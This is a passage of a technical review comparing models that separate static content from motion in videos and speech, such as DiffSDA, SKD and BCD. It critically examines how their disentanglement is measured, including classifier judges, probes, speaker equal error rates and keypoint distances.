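Part of DiffSDA's lead comes from picture quality and has little to do with separating the codes. When the models rebuilt CelebV-HQ clips without any swap, the keypoint errors were 15.0 for SPYL, 13.8 for the single-frame model and 1.26 for DiffSDA. Swapping added about 24, 15 and 6 to these errors, so DiffSDA is still well ahead on this measure. On VoxCeleb, though, swapping added 2.4 for SPYL and 1.7 for DiffSDA, a much smaller difference than the one in the table.

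DiffSDA's identity distance after a swap on VoxCeleb also looks less impressive when compared with its reconstructions. The distance was 0.37 when it reconstructed a clip and 0.846 after a swap. The two older models were at about 1 in both cases, so even their reconstructions barely resembled the person. DiffSDA produces a much more recognisable face when reconstructing, but it loses most of that advantage when the motion comes from someone else.

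To make a swap, DiffSDA runs the denoising process in reverse on the clip that supplies the motion, then starts from the noise this produces. Zisling and colleagues got better results this way than with fresh noise, but with fresh noise all information about the two clips would have to come from the codes. On VoxCeleb the noise from the reversed process has 4,096 numbers per frame, while d_t has 12, so some of the motion may bypass the dynamic codes. Probably not all of it does, because if the ablation used the same procedure, the models with a separate s for every frame also had the right noise and still got the motion wrong. A comparison with fresh noise would show how much the codes contribute. The 42-point gap on speech isn't affected, since it comes from the codes alone.

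On the older MUG test, which keeps the dynamic codes and draws a new s, DiffSDA does worse than both other models. A judge recognised the original expression in 81.15 percent of its clips, compared with 85.71 percent for SPYL and 86.90 percent for the single-frame model. Zisling and colleagues attribute the lower score to the judge, which they suspect relies on identity to recognise expressions. They show two swaps where the expression looks right but the judge's label is wrong, which is too few to show how often this happens.

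### New clips and unfamiliar data

Zisling and colleagues tested whether the codes should depend on each other in the prior by training a version with two separate diffusion models, one for s and one for the dynamic codes. They compared the generated VoxCeleb clips by Fréchet video distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated clips are from those of real ones. The distance was 65.23 with the joint model, 13 percent lower than the 75.03 with separate models. It was 582 for SPYL and 1,076 for the single-frame model.

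The prior learns from codes that the encoder has already produced, so this gain doesn't measure how well the encoder separates them. It does suggest that s and the dynamic codes share information, because modelling independent codes separately should lose nothing. Some of that information may reflect a real dependence, like the one between body shape and gait, and some may be leakage, but we can't distinguish the two using the video distance.

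After training on VoxCeleb, DiffSDA could also transfer motion between VoxCeleb clips and clips from MUG or CelebV-HQ, which it had not seen in training. The evidence for this is pictures, without measurements. In one example, a person from MUG takes on a VoxCeleb speaker's expression and also a body pose, although MUG shows only close-ups of faces. Zisling and colleagues present this as a significant adaptation. But if the camera framing stayed the same throughout the VoxCeleb clip, it was a static factor and should have come from the MUG clip. The transfer also depends on the pretrained autoencoder. A version without it, which worked directly on frames of 64 × 64 pixels, transferred identity and expression less consistently.

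The denoiser handles each frame separately, so the motion may not be perfectly smooth. Zisling and colleagues suggest combining their codes with a diffusion model that generates whole videos.

### A second diffusion model with an extra loss

DiViD attempts the same task and, like the single-frame model, computes s from the first frame and subtracts that frame's features from the others. Its static code and each of its dynamic codes have 256 numbers, so d_t isn't small enough to keep static information out. Gheisari and Genovesio instead add a second loss term, the sum of (s · d_t)² over all frames, which is zero when s is at right angles to every dynamic code.

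Two codes at right angles can still hold the same information. If s = (a, 0) and d_t = (0, a), their dot product is zero, but both codes reveal a. The extra term still helped in practice. Gheisari and Genovesio tested swaps on MHAD, a set of 861 clips in which eight people perform 27 actions, and used a classifier to check the results. DiViD got both the person and the action right in 30.2 percent of swaps, compared with 13.4 percent without the extra term and about 16 to 17 percent for SPYL and the single-frame model. Of these two older models, SPYL often copied the clip that supplied the motion, including the person, while the single-frame model kept the person but didn't transfer the action.

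DiViD's static and dynamic codes still contain much of each other's information. Probes that predicted the action from the static code s and the person from the dynamic codes were right 70 percent of the time on average, while guessing would be right about 8 percent of the time. A diffusion decoder makes the pictures sharper, but it doesn't prevent this leakage by itself.

### Methods built for moving faces

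Animators have long had tools that transfer motion between real videos. FOMM, one of the best known, finds keypoints in a source picture and in a driving video, estimates how the region around each keypoint moves, and warps the source picture to match. It learns the keypoints without labels, but it assumes that motion consists of shifting parts of an image, so it doesn't obviously extend to speech or hospital records. DiffSDA can handle both by changing only the network around its codes. Zisling and colleagues did not compare DiffSDA with animation methods.

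In *Bitrate-Controlled Diffusion for Disentangling Motion and Content in Video*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did make such a comparison for their own general model, BCD, which has one content code per clip, one motion code per frame and a diffusion decoder. They limit the amount of information in the motion code rather than its size. Each code is a combination of entries from learned lists, and the loss keeps its average information at a target. The target is 160 bits per frame for talking heads and 6 bits for Sprites, almost exactly what it takes to identify one of the 72 poses.

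The test used talking heads from TED videos. Li and colleagues fitted a 3D head model to each result and measured how much its movement differed from the movement in the driving video. All errors below are in hundredths.

| Method | Knowledge specific to video or faces | Motion error | Face similarity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOMM | Keypoints and warping | 24.3 | 0.76 |
| LivePortrait | Keypoints and warping | 24.6 | 0.69 |
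| HyperReenact | 3D model of the face | 3.94 | 0.58 |
| BCD | None in the model itself | 3.13 | 0.69 |

The keypoint methods assume that the source picture and the first driving frame show the same pose. Many of the random pairs in the test show different poses, which puts these methods at a disadvantage. They still preserve the face well because they reuse the source picture. The 3D face model gives accurate motion, but its results look like computer renderings.

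BCD is general, but it needs a lot of data (the talking-head set has over 400 hours of video), and the best bit limit depends on the data set. Li and colleagues set theirs slightly below the rate that an existing compression method needs for talking heads. The bit limit isn't enough on its own, so in training the model also takes the content code from the first half of a clip and the motion codes from the second half, then rebuilds the second half. Without this step, the motion error rose from 3.13 to 41.5, higher than for any of the animation methods.

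### Content and motion latents in video generators

Current video generators usually work on compressed clips, and several recent compressors store content and motion separately. *LaMD* (2023), an early example, uses a diffusion model to generate only the motion for a given picture. These designs are meant mainly to save computation, so their latents don't have to match static and dynamic factors.

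*Efficient Video Diffusion Models via Content-Frame Motion-Latent Decomposition* (Yu, Nie and colleagues, 2024) represents 16 frames by one content frame and a small motion latent. The content frame is a learned weighted average of all the frames. It looks enough like an ordinary picture that a pretrained image generator can learn to produce it, and a small second model adds the motion. The full model, CMD, generates a clip of 512 × 1024 pixels in 3.1 seconds, with about a twentieth of the computation of ModelScope, an earlier text-to-video model. But the content frame is garbled where something moves, such as an arm, so it still contains traces of the motion. CMD is also limited mainly to 16-frame clips.

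*VidTwin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) divides a clip by speed and level of detail. Its "structure" latent holds the main objects and slow movement, and its "dynamics" latent holds fast movement and fine detail, including colour. Combining the structure latent from a video of a house with the dynamics latent from another video produced the house in the second video's colours. Anyone who read the two latents as static and dynamic codes would wrongly expect to find colour in the structure latent. The division still improves compression. The two latents together have 0.20 percent as many numbers as the clip, and replacing them with a single latent of similar size lowered reconstruction quality from 26.1 to 23.5 decibels.

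MotionStrata stores the first frame as content and divides the motion into a slow part and a detailed part. Sun and colleagues say they are not trying to give the parts independent meanings. They retrained several competing models on the same clips. At VidTwin's level of compression, the smallest version of MotionStrata reached 28.4 decibels, compared with 25.5 for VidTwin. This is a good reason for someone who only needs compact video to give up on separating the factors cleanly.

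A moving camera raises a different problem, because a wall then moves across the image although it is static in the world. *VideoTok4D* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) handles this with information that no general method has. The model receives the camera's position for each frame and uses existing networks to estimate depth and image motion. From these it calculates how every point would move if only the camera moved, and it passes only the regions that move differently to the dynamic branch. It can then show the scene from a new camera path. Training used scenes filmed by ten synchronised cameras, which ordinary video collections don't provide.

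Chen and colleagues also tested what the two groups of codes contain by having a small network track points through the scene. With the static codes, its error was 0.29 on still points and 0.71 on moving ones. With the dynamic codes, the errors were 0.70 and 0.29, respectively. They describe this as specialisation "rather than a strict decomposition". Running the same network without any codes would be a useful baseline, because it would show whether an error of 0.7 means that a group holds almost no information about the other kind of point or still a fair amount.

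## Testing whether the two codes are separate

A result from a separation test means little without a baseline. It also depends on whether the test examines the clips a model generates or the codes themselves. For the same model, the codes can contain far more leaked information than is detectable in the clips.

### Redrawing one code

The usual test on MUG keeps the dynamic codes of a real clip, draws a new static code from the prior and decodes the two together. The result counts as a success if a classifier, trained on labelled real clips to recognise people and expressions, identifies the original expression in the decoded clip.

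In most published tables, "accuracy" means the share of successes. Random guessing among six expressions would give an accuracy of 16.7 percent. A swap test instead takes the new static code from another real clip, so the correct identity is also known.

Many papers also report three scores computed from the judge's probabilities. H(y|x) is the entropy of the judge's prediction for one clip, averaged over clips, and it is low when the judge gives one label most of the probability. H(y) is the entropy of the predictions pooled over all clips, and it is high when every label occurs about equally often. The inception score is exp(H(y) − H(y|x)), so its maximum is the number of labels. For Li and Mandt's model on MUG, *Contrastively Disentangled Sequential Variational Autoencoder* reports H(y) = 1.657 and H(y|x) = 0.374, which gives an inception score of e^1.283, or about 3.6 out of a possible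 6.

These three scores are calculated without the correct answer, so a model that always swapped smiles and frowns could reach the maximum. They also don't measure whether the character changed. On Sprites, the best models have H(y) = 2.197, which is ln 9, so the labels must be the nine actions that the test holds fixed. The names are also used inconsistently. For example, "inter-entropy" means H(y) in the C-DSVAE paper and H(y|x) in the paper by Berman and colleagues.

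### Why the MUG scores overstate progress

Accuracy on MUG has risen considerably since 2018. Li and Mandt did not use MUG, so their model's score comes from later experiments. SKD, a model from 2023, represents motion as repeated multiplication by a matrix.

| Model | Year | Expression preserved |
|---|---|---|
| MoCoGAN | 2017 | 63.12% |
| Li and Mandt | 2018 | 54.29% |
| S3VAE | 2020 | 70.51% |
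| R-WAE | 2021 | 71.25% |
| C-DSVAE | 2021 | 81.16% |
| SKD | 2023 | 77.45% |
| SPYL | 2023 | 85.71% |
| Single-frame model | 2024 | 86.90% |
| DiffSDA | 2025 | 81.15% |

A model can do well on this test even if its static code has collapsed, because the new clip is then just a reconstruction of the original. The clip still shows the same person, but the accuracy doesn't measure whether the person changed.

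Berman and colleagues therefore also recorded how often the judge still recognised the original person, which would happen by chance in 1 of 52 clips, or 1.92 percent. The rate was close to chance for their single-frame model (2.89 percent), SPYL (3.63 percent) and C-DSVAE (3.75 percent). When they trained the single-frame model without its subtraction step, the rate rose to 39.82 percent. Yet this version preserved the expression in 83.31 percent of clips, more than C-DSVAE did. The usual accuracy alone would therefore have ranked it above C-DSVAE, even though it leaks far more according to the same judge.

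The judge's errors are a second problem. Most of the single-frame model's mistakes involve expressions that look alike, and Berman and colleagues found about 35 percent confusion between fear and surprise. If each were mistaken for the other 35 percent of the time and the remaining four expressions were always classified correctly, the accuracy would be 88 percent. This one pair could account for most of the errors, and a higher score may only mean that a model's fearful and surprised faces are easier for the judge to tell apart.

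Zisling and colleagues report that their judge was right on more than 99 percent of real test clips, although they suspect it relies on identity. Both can be true because the judge also has to identify the person, so its training and test clips must show the same people. It could have learned what each of them looks like when afraid without learning what fear looks like on a stranger. Drawing a new s produces faces that were not in its training data, so its accuracy on real clips may be a poor guide to its accuracy on generated ones. Having people label a few hundred generated clips would be a better check.

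The latest gains are also small. The single-frame model scores 1.2 points higher than SPYL, and both scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 over 300 repetitions. Those repetitions probably redraw codes for one trained model, since training 300 models would take a lot of compute. If so, they don't show whether the ranking would stay the same if the models were retrained.

### Probing the codes

The redrawing test also works in the other direction. One keeps s, draws new dynamic codes and runs the judge. The person should stay the same, but the original expression should appear only as often as expected by chance.

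A probe tests the codes without using the decoder. Berman and colleagues encoded the clips and trained two classifiers on 80 percent of the static codes, one to predict the person and the other to predict the expression. They tested the classifiers on the remaining codes, then did the same with the dynamic codes. The table gives their results for both tests.

| Test and model | Person from s | Expression from s | Person from dynamic codes | Expression from dynamic codes |
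|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1.92% | 16.66% | 1.92% | 16.66% |
| Redrawing: C-DSVAE | 99.12% | 29.90% | 3.75% | 81.16% |
| Redrawing: SPYL | 99.45% | 27.65% | 3.63% | 85.71% |
| Redrawing: single-frame | 99.42% | 20.85% | 2.89% | 86.90% |
| Probe: C-DSVAE | 98.75% | 76.25% | 26.25% | 82.50% |
| Probe: SPYL | 98.12% | 68.75% | 10.00% | 85.62% |
| Probe: single-frame | 99.35% | 45.06% | 11.36% | 85.51% |

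The leakage gap is the accuracy for the factor a code should contain minus the accuracy for the factor it should not. For C-DSVAE's static code, the gap is 99.12 − 29.90 = 69.22 points with redrawing and 98.75 − 76.25 = 22.50 points with the probe, which the paper misprints as 22.25. For the single-frame model, the gap is 78.57 points with redrawing and 54.29 points with the probe. A perfect static code would have a gap of 100 − 16.67 = 83.33 points.

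Redrawing measures only the information the decoder uses, so it can miss information that a probe finds in the code. Suppose s stores the size of a smile as a number m, and the decoder draws a smile of size d + 0.1m. Changing d then affects the smile ten times as much as changing m by the same amount, so the judge mostly detects the new expression. A probe can still read m from s perfectly, no matter how little the decoder uses it.

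A probe's accuracy also puts a lower limit on the amount of leaked information. For K equally frequent labels and an error rate e, Fano's inequality gives

I ≥ log₂ K − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1)

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). With six expressions and C-DSVAE's error rate of 0.2375, this is 2.58 − 0.79 − 0.55 = 1.24 bits. Almost half of the information about the expression is therefore present in the static code, even though the model's training objective penalises this overlap. The minimum for the single-frame model is about 0.3 bits. Some leakage was to be expected there, because its decoder needs s to supply the expression in the reference frame. A stronger classifier could find more in either model.

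Which test matters more depends on the use. An animator who only wants to swap faces can rely on redrawing and swapping. Someone who wants to read s as a description of the person, or to remove a speaker's identity from the dynamic codes, needs the probe. The ranking of models can also depend on the test. The single-frame model's dynamic codes leak less about the person than SPYL's when measured by redrawing, but slightly more when measured by probing, although the probing difference is within the noise.

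Redrawing can still detect changes in leakage within one kind of model. When Berman and colleagues picked a new random reference frame for every training batch, the original expression appeared in 29.45 percent of clips with redrawn dynamics, up from 20.85 percent. They attribute the increase to the static encoder receiving many frames of the same clip. When they used the middle or last frame throughout, the figure was only about 22 percent.

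Both tests need labels for both kinds of factor, which many data sets lack. On Jester, a large collection of hand gestures, a probe recognised the gesture from the single-frame model's dynamic codes in 68.2 percent of cases and from SPYL's in 27 percent. But Jester has no labels for the person, and dynamic codes that stored whole frames might score just as well. The tests on hospital and air-quality records have a similar limitation, since they check whether the static label can be predicted from s but not whether it can be predicted from the dynamic codes.

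### Matching speakers

For speech, the standard measure is the equal error rate (EER). Two recordings count as the same speaker if the cosine similarity between their codes exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold wrongly accepts fewer pairs from different speakers but wrongly rejects more pairs from the same speaker. The EER is the value of these two error rates at the threshold where they are equal. An EER of 5 percent means that this threshold accepts 5 percent of different-speaker pairs and rejects 5 percent of same-speaker pairs.

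A good static code has a low EER, and a dynamic code free of speaker information has an EER near 50 percent. Papers usually rank models by the difference between the two EERs. The table combines results that Zisling and colleagues report for two data sets.

| Model | TIMIT static | TIMIT dynamic | TIMIT gap | LibriSpeech static | LibriSpeech dynamic | LibriSpeech gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
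| FHVAE | 5.06% | 22.77% | 17.71 | – | – | – |
| Li and Mandt | 5.64% | 19.20% | 13.56 | 15.06% | 28.94% | 13.87 |
| S3VAE | 5.02% | 25.51% | 20.49 | – | – | – |
| R-WAE | 4.73% | 23.41% | 18.68 | – | – | – |
| C-DSVAE | 4.03% | 31.81% | 27.78 | – | – | – |
| SKD | 4.46% | 26.78% | 22.32 | – | – | – |
| SPYL | 3.41% | 33.22% | 29.81 | 24.87% | 49.76% | 24.89 |
| Single-frame model | 3.50% | 34.62% | 31.11 | 16.75% | 22.61% | 5.86 |
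| DiffSDA | 4.43% | 46.72% | 42.29 | 11.02% | 45.94% | 34.93 |

The single-frame model ranks second on TIMIT but last of the four on LibriSpeech, behind Li and Mandt's 2018 model. (The paper prints the single-frame model's gap as 5.58, but its two error rates differ by 5.86.) The single-frame model and DiffSDA share several authors, so unfamiliarity with the single-frame model is unlikely to explain the result. Its settings may not have suited the new data, or many LibriSpeech segments may begin with a pause, which would leave little to learn about the voice from a single frame, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

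The TIMIT column combines results from different experimental setups. Berman and colleagues cut speech into 200-millisecond pieces, as Li and Mandt did, while Zisling and colleagues used 580-millisecond pieces and different audio features for DiffSDA. Their figures for the older models match those from papers that used the shorter pieces. Longer pieces give the encoder more speech to identify a voice from, so some of DiffSDA's lead could come from the data preparation. The FHVAE row understates that older model's performance because its static error comes from the version without the extra loss term. With that term, the gap was 20 points, about the same as S3VAE's.

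A high dynamic EER can also be misleading, because a code of pure noise would score 50 percent. SPYL scored 49.76 percent on LibriSpeech, close to the ideal 50, but its squared reconstruction error there was 0.44, about 65 times that of the single-frame model. An automatic estimate of listener ratings gave SPYL's audio 2.2 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for the original recordings. Its dynamic codes may have lost much of the speech along with the speaker's identity.

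DiffSDA reconstructs LibriSpeech far more accurately, and it scored 3.4 for sound quality. But its dynamic codes have only two numbers per time step, so some of the detail may come from the starting noise, as in the video swaps. Training a speech recogniser on the dynamic codes alone would show whether they contain the words.

Cosine similarity is also a weak detector of speaker information. One coordinate could identify the speaker perfectly but hardly affect the similarity if the other coordinates vary much more. An EER near 50 percent therefore doesn't prove that the information is absent, and training a probe to predict speaker identity is a useful additional test.

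### Distances between faces and between keypoints

The identity distance and keypoint error in the DiffSDA experiments, usually called average Euclidean distance (AED) and average keypoint distance (AKD), do not require labels on the test data. AED compares the generated clip with the one that supplied s, using vectors that a face recognition network computes from each frame. AKD compares the generated clip with the one that supplied the motion, using detected points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. For videos of whole bodies, Zisling and colleagues instead use a person re-identification network for AED and a pose estimator for AKD.

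They call these metrics unsupervised, which is accurate for the data being tested, but labels enter indirectly through the outside tools, as in S3VAE. Both metrics also depend on how well those tools work on small or blurred pictures.

Even a perfect swap has an AKD above zero when the two faces have different shapes. If the woman's eyes are two pixels further apart than the man's, each will be about one pixel off even when she copies his movement exactly. Zisling and colleagues therefore use a fixed list of clip pairs, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the bias. A dynamic code that also contains the man's face shape can lower the AKD, which may partly explain why larger dynamic codes had lower AKDs on VoxCeleb. Measuring each point's movement from its position in the first frame would reduce the problem.

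AED can mislead in the opposite way, because a model that ignores the new dynamic codes and returns the original clip would do very well. The two metrics therefore need to appear together, along with some reference values. On MUG they give a different ranking from the judge:

| Model | Expression preserved, by judge | AED after swap | AKD after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-DSVAE | 81.16% | 0.774 | 1.170 |
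| SPYL | 85.71% | 0.766 | 1.132 |
| Single-frame model | 86.90% | 0.773 | 1.118 |
| DiffSDA | 81.15% | 0.751 | 0.802 |

DiffSDA ranks last on the judge's test and first on both distance measures. Part of this discrepancy may come from a difference in procedure, since the judge's test draws s from the prior while the swaps use codes from real clips. The AED values are so close that they hardly distinguish the models. Knowing the average distance between two clips of the same person, and between clips of two different people, would help in interpreting the value of 0.75.

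### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Another group of scores starts from a classifier that predicts each factor from the whole representation. Barami and colleagues adapt three of them to sequences:

- Modularity is high if each part of the code holds information about only one factor.
- Compactness is high if each factor depends on only a small part of the code.
- Explicitness is high if the classifier predicts the factors accurately.

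Modularity and compactness are usually calculated from a table of importances, which records how much the classifier relies on each part of the code for each factor. Suppose the static code has importance 0.9 for identity and 0.1 for expression. The entropy of these shares is 0.47 bits, and the maximum for two factors is 1 bit, so the static code's modularity is 1 − 0.47/1 = 0.53. If it were important only for identity, its modularity would be 1. Compactness uses the same formula, but with the shares taken over the parts of the code for one factor.

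These scores don't require a decoder, so they also work for sensor data, where a swap is hard to interpret. But they can miss leakage when both codes contain the same information. If the expression is easy to read from the dynamic codes, the classifier may give no importance to a second copy in s. Training one probe on s alone and another on the dynamic codes alone avoids this problem.

Barami and colleagues also check whether static properties stay constant from frame to frame within a generated clip. This detects faults that a single label per clip can miss, such as a character's hair changing colour halfway through.

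### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model could replace judges that need labels for every new data set. In Barami and colleagues' method, the vision-language model first describes how pairs of clips differ. A language model groups these descriptions into factors such as hair colour or lighting and drops the rare ones. The vision-language model then collects a short list of values for each factor and, during testing, picks the one that best fits a generated clip.

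Barami and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on 100 samples from VoxCeleb:

| Factor | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Sex | 100% |
| Background | 92% |
| Hair colour | 84% |
| Hairstyle | 81% |
| Lighting | 72% |
| Shirt colour | 63% |

With 100 samples, the figure for shirt colour is uncertain by about 9 points either way. Barami and colleagues think lighting and shirt colour are ambiguous to people too. None of these six factors is an expression or a movement, so the table offers no evidence about judging the dynamic codes.

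They also ranked six models twice, once with true labels and once with labels from the vision-language model. The rankings agreed almost perfectly on Sprites and on 3D Shapes, a data set of simple coloured objects. Rankings can agree even when many labels are wrong. Suppose the vision-language model recognises shirt colour 63 percent of the time and its errors are spread evenly over five other colours. Two models that preserve the colour in 90 and 80 percent of clips would then score about 57 and 52 percent. The difference shrinks by almost half, but the order stays the same.

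This works only if the errors are equally likely for every model. A judge that is less accurate on blurry output would penalise a variational autoencoder more than a diffusion model, however well each separates its codes. Sprites and 3D Shapes are clean synthetic data with clear-cut factors, so agreement on them is weak evidence of agreement on real footage. For now, each model's output still needs a sample of human labels, including labels for the movements.

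### Choosing a model without labels

Labels can also influence results before the final test, when researchers choose settings and decide which trained model to keep. *Contrastively Disentangled Sequential Variational Autoencoder* lists values for C-DSVAE's loss weights and four learning rates, which together make 112 possible combinations. The paper doesn't separately define the "validation accuracy" used to choose between them, but the only accuracy it defines comes from the judge, so labels very probably helped to choose the model.

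The effect can be large. If all 112 combinations were equally good on average, and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best one would score 7 or 8 points above the average. Testing it on new clips would remove the luck due to the validation clips but not the luck due to a good training run. The chosen model might really be better, but no one could have identified it without labels.

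Copying the published settings is unreliable. Berman and colleagues searched automatically for two weights in their objective, and the best values varied greatly between datasets. The weight on reconstructing the reference frame, for example, was 0.35 for MUG and 0.0006 for TIMIT.

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to pick out good models without labels, but they studied models of still images. Their result doesn't automatically apply to sequences, where sharing s across frames adds a useful constraint. Even with sequences, though, we can't use the training objective to pick out good models, as the sensor example showed. Encoding a swapped clip again, as in Luo and colleagues' swapping losses, is a test that needs no labels. But a model with a collapsed static code can pass it unless the encoder also has to recover a randomly drawn s.

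A fairer procedure is to choose the settings on one labelled data set and use them unchanged on another. If the second data set needs its own tuning, researchers can use a small labelled sample, as long as they keep it separate from the test data and report its size. They should also count the labels used to build any outside tool they used to select a model.

### A minimum set of tests

For a new model, it is reasonable to ask for at least the following:

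- Redraw each code in turn and label both factors each time. This gives four rates, which should appear next to chance and next to the judge's accuracy on plain reconstructions. People should check a sample of the judge's labels on generated clips.
- Train separate probes on s and on the full series of dynamic codes, each for both kinds of factor. Use the random draws that the decoder receives as well as the encoder's means. Repeating the probes with an untrained encoder shows how much of the result is due to training.
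- Check that the dynamic codes contain the content they are supposed to contain. For speech, this means recognising the words from them, in addition to reporting both EERs and the reconstruction quality.
- If there are no labels for swaps of real faces, report AED and AKD together on a fixed list of pairs, with values for reconstructions, for two clips of the same person and for two different people.
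- Test on a second data set without changing the settings, preferably with people or speakers who were not in the training data.
- Train the model at least five times with different random seeds and report every run. State how many settings were tried, which score decided between them and how many labels that score required.

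## Finding and changing single attributes within each code

A model can do well on all of these tests while hair, age and sex remain mixed inside the static code s. If training stores hair colour h and age a as s_1 = h + a and s_2 = h − a, a user can change hair colour alone only by changing both coordinates by the same amount, and can't tell this from the coordinates themselves. Researchers can try to build a direction for each attribute into the model or look for one after training.

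### A matrix that moves the codes forward

Berman, Naiman and Azencot (2023), in *Multifactor Sequential Disentanglement via Structured Koopman Autoencoders*, build the directions into the model. Their structured Koopman autoencoder, SKD, starts without separate static and dynamic codes. An encoder turns each frame into a single code z_t, a row of k numbers, and the model looks for one matrix C that turns every code into the next:

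z_{t+1} ≈ z_t C

The idea comes from Koopman theory, which dates from 1931. In this theory, even a nonlinear system evolves linearly when described by enough quantities, possibly infinitely many. SKD assumes that a few dozen are enough. For every batch of clips, the model calculates the matrix C that gives the smallest squared prediction error, as in linear regression, so C isn't part of the network's weights. The gradient passes through this calculation to the encoder.

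An eigenvector of C is a row φ that the matrix only multiplies by a number λ, its eigenvalue, so φC = λφ. If λ = 1, whatever a code contains along φ stays the same from frame to frame. If λ is smaller than 1 in size, it shrinks. Take this matrix as an example:

C = [0.75 0.25; 0.25 0.75]

It has the eigenvector (1, 1) with eigenvalue 1 and the eigenvector (1, −1) with eigenvalue 0.5. A clip that starts at (5, 1) has 3 parts of (1, 1) and 2 parts of (1, −1). Over four steps it develops as follows:

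| Step | Code z | Amount along (1, 1) | Amount along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | (4, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | (3.5, 2.5) | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (3.25, 2.75) | 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | (3.125, 2.875) | 3 | 0.125 |

Both coordinates of z change at every step, so neither is static, but the amount along (1, 1) is always 3. To give this clip the static content of another clip whose amount is −1, we replace the 3 with −1 in every frame's code. The first code becomes −1 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1) = (1, −3). The decoder then turns the new codes into frames.

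An ordinary Koopman autoencoder's eigenvalues are unconstrained, so it may have none equal to 1. SKD therefore adds a penalty on the eigenvalues to the reconstruction and prediction errors. The user chooses how many eigenvalues should be static, and the penalty for those is the average of |λ − 1|². Each of the others adds its size |λ| to the penalty only if that exceeds a threshold. On Sprites, the codes have 40 numbers per frame, 8 eigenvalues are static and the threshold is 0.5. In example pictures from a version without the static penalty, swapping the static part did not change the character.

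The threshold favours motion that decays. A component with eigenvalue 0.5 shrinks to less than 1 percent of its initial size within seven steps. A walk that repeats every eight frames needs a pair of complex eigenvalues, 0.71 ± 0.71i, with magnitude 1, so the standard penalty discourages it. SKD still animates the walking characters in Sprites, probably because the linear prediction only has to be roughly right and the decoder has its own LSTM. For a swinging pendulum or a ball moving outwards, Berman and colleagues suggest another penalty, which only keeps the dynamic eigenvalues away from 1. Choosing between the two penalties requires knowing something about the motion in advance.

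### Why eigenvalues don't separate hair from skin

SKD treats every eigenvector as a potential separate factor. This is reasonable for the dynamic eigenvectors, because different eigenvalues have well-determined directions. The static eigenvalues, however, should all be 1. If φ_hair and φ_skin both have eigenvalue 1, so does φ_hair + φ_skin, and nothing in the matrix distinguishes the pure directions from the mixture. The better the static penalty works, the less the matrix determines the individual static directions. In practice the eigenvalues might be 0.998 and 1.001, which does determine two directions, but such small differences can easily depend on which clips are in the batch.

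Berman and colleagues' observations fit this explanation. Hair colour used one eigenvector in one batch, two in another and three in a third. The researchers therefore have to find the hair directions again for each batch, either by looking at swapped characters or with a classifier trained on labels. The classifier method swaps a subset of the static components between clips, decodes the results and checks how far the classifier's accuracy on hair colour drops. With 8 static eigenvectors there are 255 subsets to test, but many can be skipped because the eigenvectors for one attribute are often neighbours when sorted by eigenvalue.

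They then tested the chosen directions on Sprites by giving each character the hair of a random other character. The new hair colour was right in 90.2 percent of cases. Skin colour matched the other character in 17.4 percent, close to the 16.7 percent expected by chance, so swapping the hair did not also transfer skin colour. The trousers matched in 35.5 percent. If we assume that the remaining matches were due to chance, about 23 percent of the characters received the other character's trousers as well. Swapping skin colour was less reliable, with the right skin in 72.7 percent of cases, and the trousers again matched more often than chance, in 30.6 percent. The method does control single attributes here, but the cartoons' attributes all vary independently, and they used labels to choose the directions.

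SKD also has no prior for static codes. For the standard tests on Sprites and MUG, Berman and colleagues created each new static code by taking a randomly weighted average over a batch of 256 clips. If the weights are similar in size, the averages all fall close to the batch mean, so every clip gets nearly the same average face. This makes SKD's 77 percent on MUG hard to compare with results from models that generate clearly different people.

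### One matrix for every sequence

Barami and colleagues modified SKD in 2025 by allowing only one static eigenvector and treating all the others as dynamic. This failed when they used one matrix per batch. Matrices with 8 rows or fewer could not reconstruct the clips. In large matrices, the dynamic components captured the static information, because a single shared eigenvector leaves only one number per clip to encode all of it.

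SSM-SKD (for "single static mode") therefore calculates a separate matrix for each sequence. The static eigenvector can now point in a different direction for each clip, so the direction carries information. The static code is the part of z along this eigenvector, written in all k coordinates. In the example above, it is 3 × (1, 1) = (3, 3). A second clip might have the static eigenvector (2, 1) and the static code (4, 2). If the first coordinate stands for hair, swapping only that coordinate changes the first clip's static code to (4, 3). Adding the first clip's own dynamic part for the first frame, (2, −2), gives (6, 1).

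Barami and colleagues argue that this forces the static factors to be orthogonal, because the coordinates of a vector are at right angles. But the coordinate axes of any vector are at right angles, whatever the coordinates contain. As with other static codes, we could rotate every z_t and let the decoder undo the rotation without changing the reconstruction error, the prediction error or the eigenvalues. If training does produce readable coordinates, the cause must be the networks or the way they learn.

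Fitting a matrix to one short clip also weakens the assumption of linear motion. A Sprites clip has eight frames, so it has seven pairs of successive codes, and Barami and colleagues tried codes with 15 to 54 numbers. With so few pairs, some matrix almost always fits all of them exactly, however the character moves. SKD had to fit 224 pairs with one 40-row matrix, so the linearity assumption was a real restriction. SSM-SKD therefore depends much more on the eigenvalue penalty.

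### Looking for directions after training

Principal component analysis needs no labels and works with a model that is already trained. It finds the direction in which a set of codes varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Zisling and colleagues applied it to DiffSDA, their diffusion model. They drew 32,768 static codes from the model's prior, computed the principal components and moved the code of a real clip along one of them:

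new s = s + α√h · σv

Here v is a principal component of length 1, h is the number of coordinates, σ contains each coordinate's standard deviation, and σv is the coordinate-by-coordinate product of σ and v. With α = 1, a typical coordinate moves by about one standard deviation. The decoder combines the new s with the original dynamic codes.

Zisling and colleagues then looked at the resulting videos and named the directions. Some static directions made a person look more masculine or feminine, or older or younger. Others changed the brightness of the hair, the colour of the skin or, in one case, how blurry the video was. Directions in the dynamic codes turned the head or opened the mouth and eyes. The researchers say that the other static features and the motion were fully preserved, but they support this with a selection of pictures and don't measure what else changed. They leave a full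 separation into several factors for future work.

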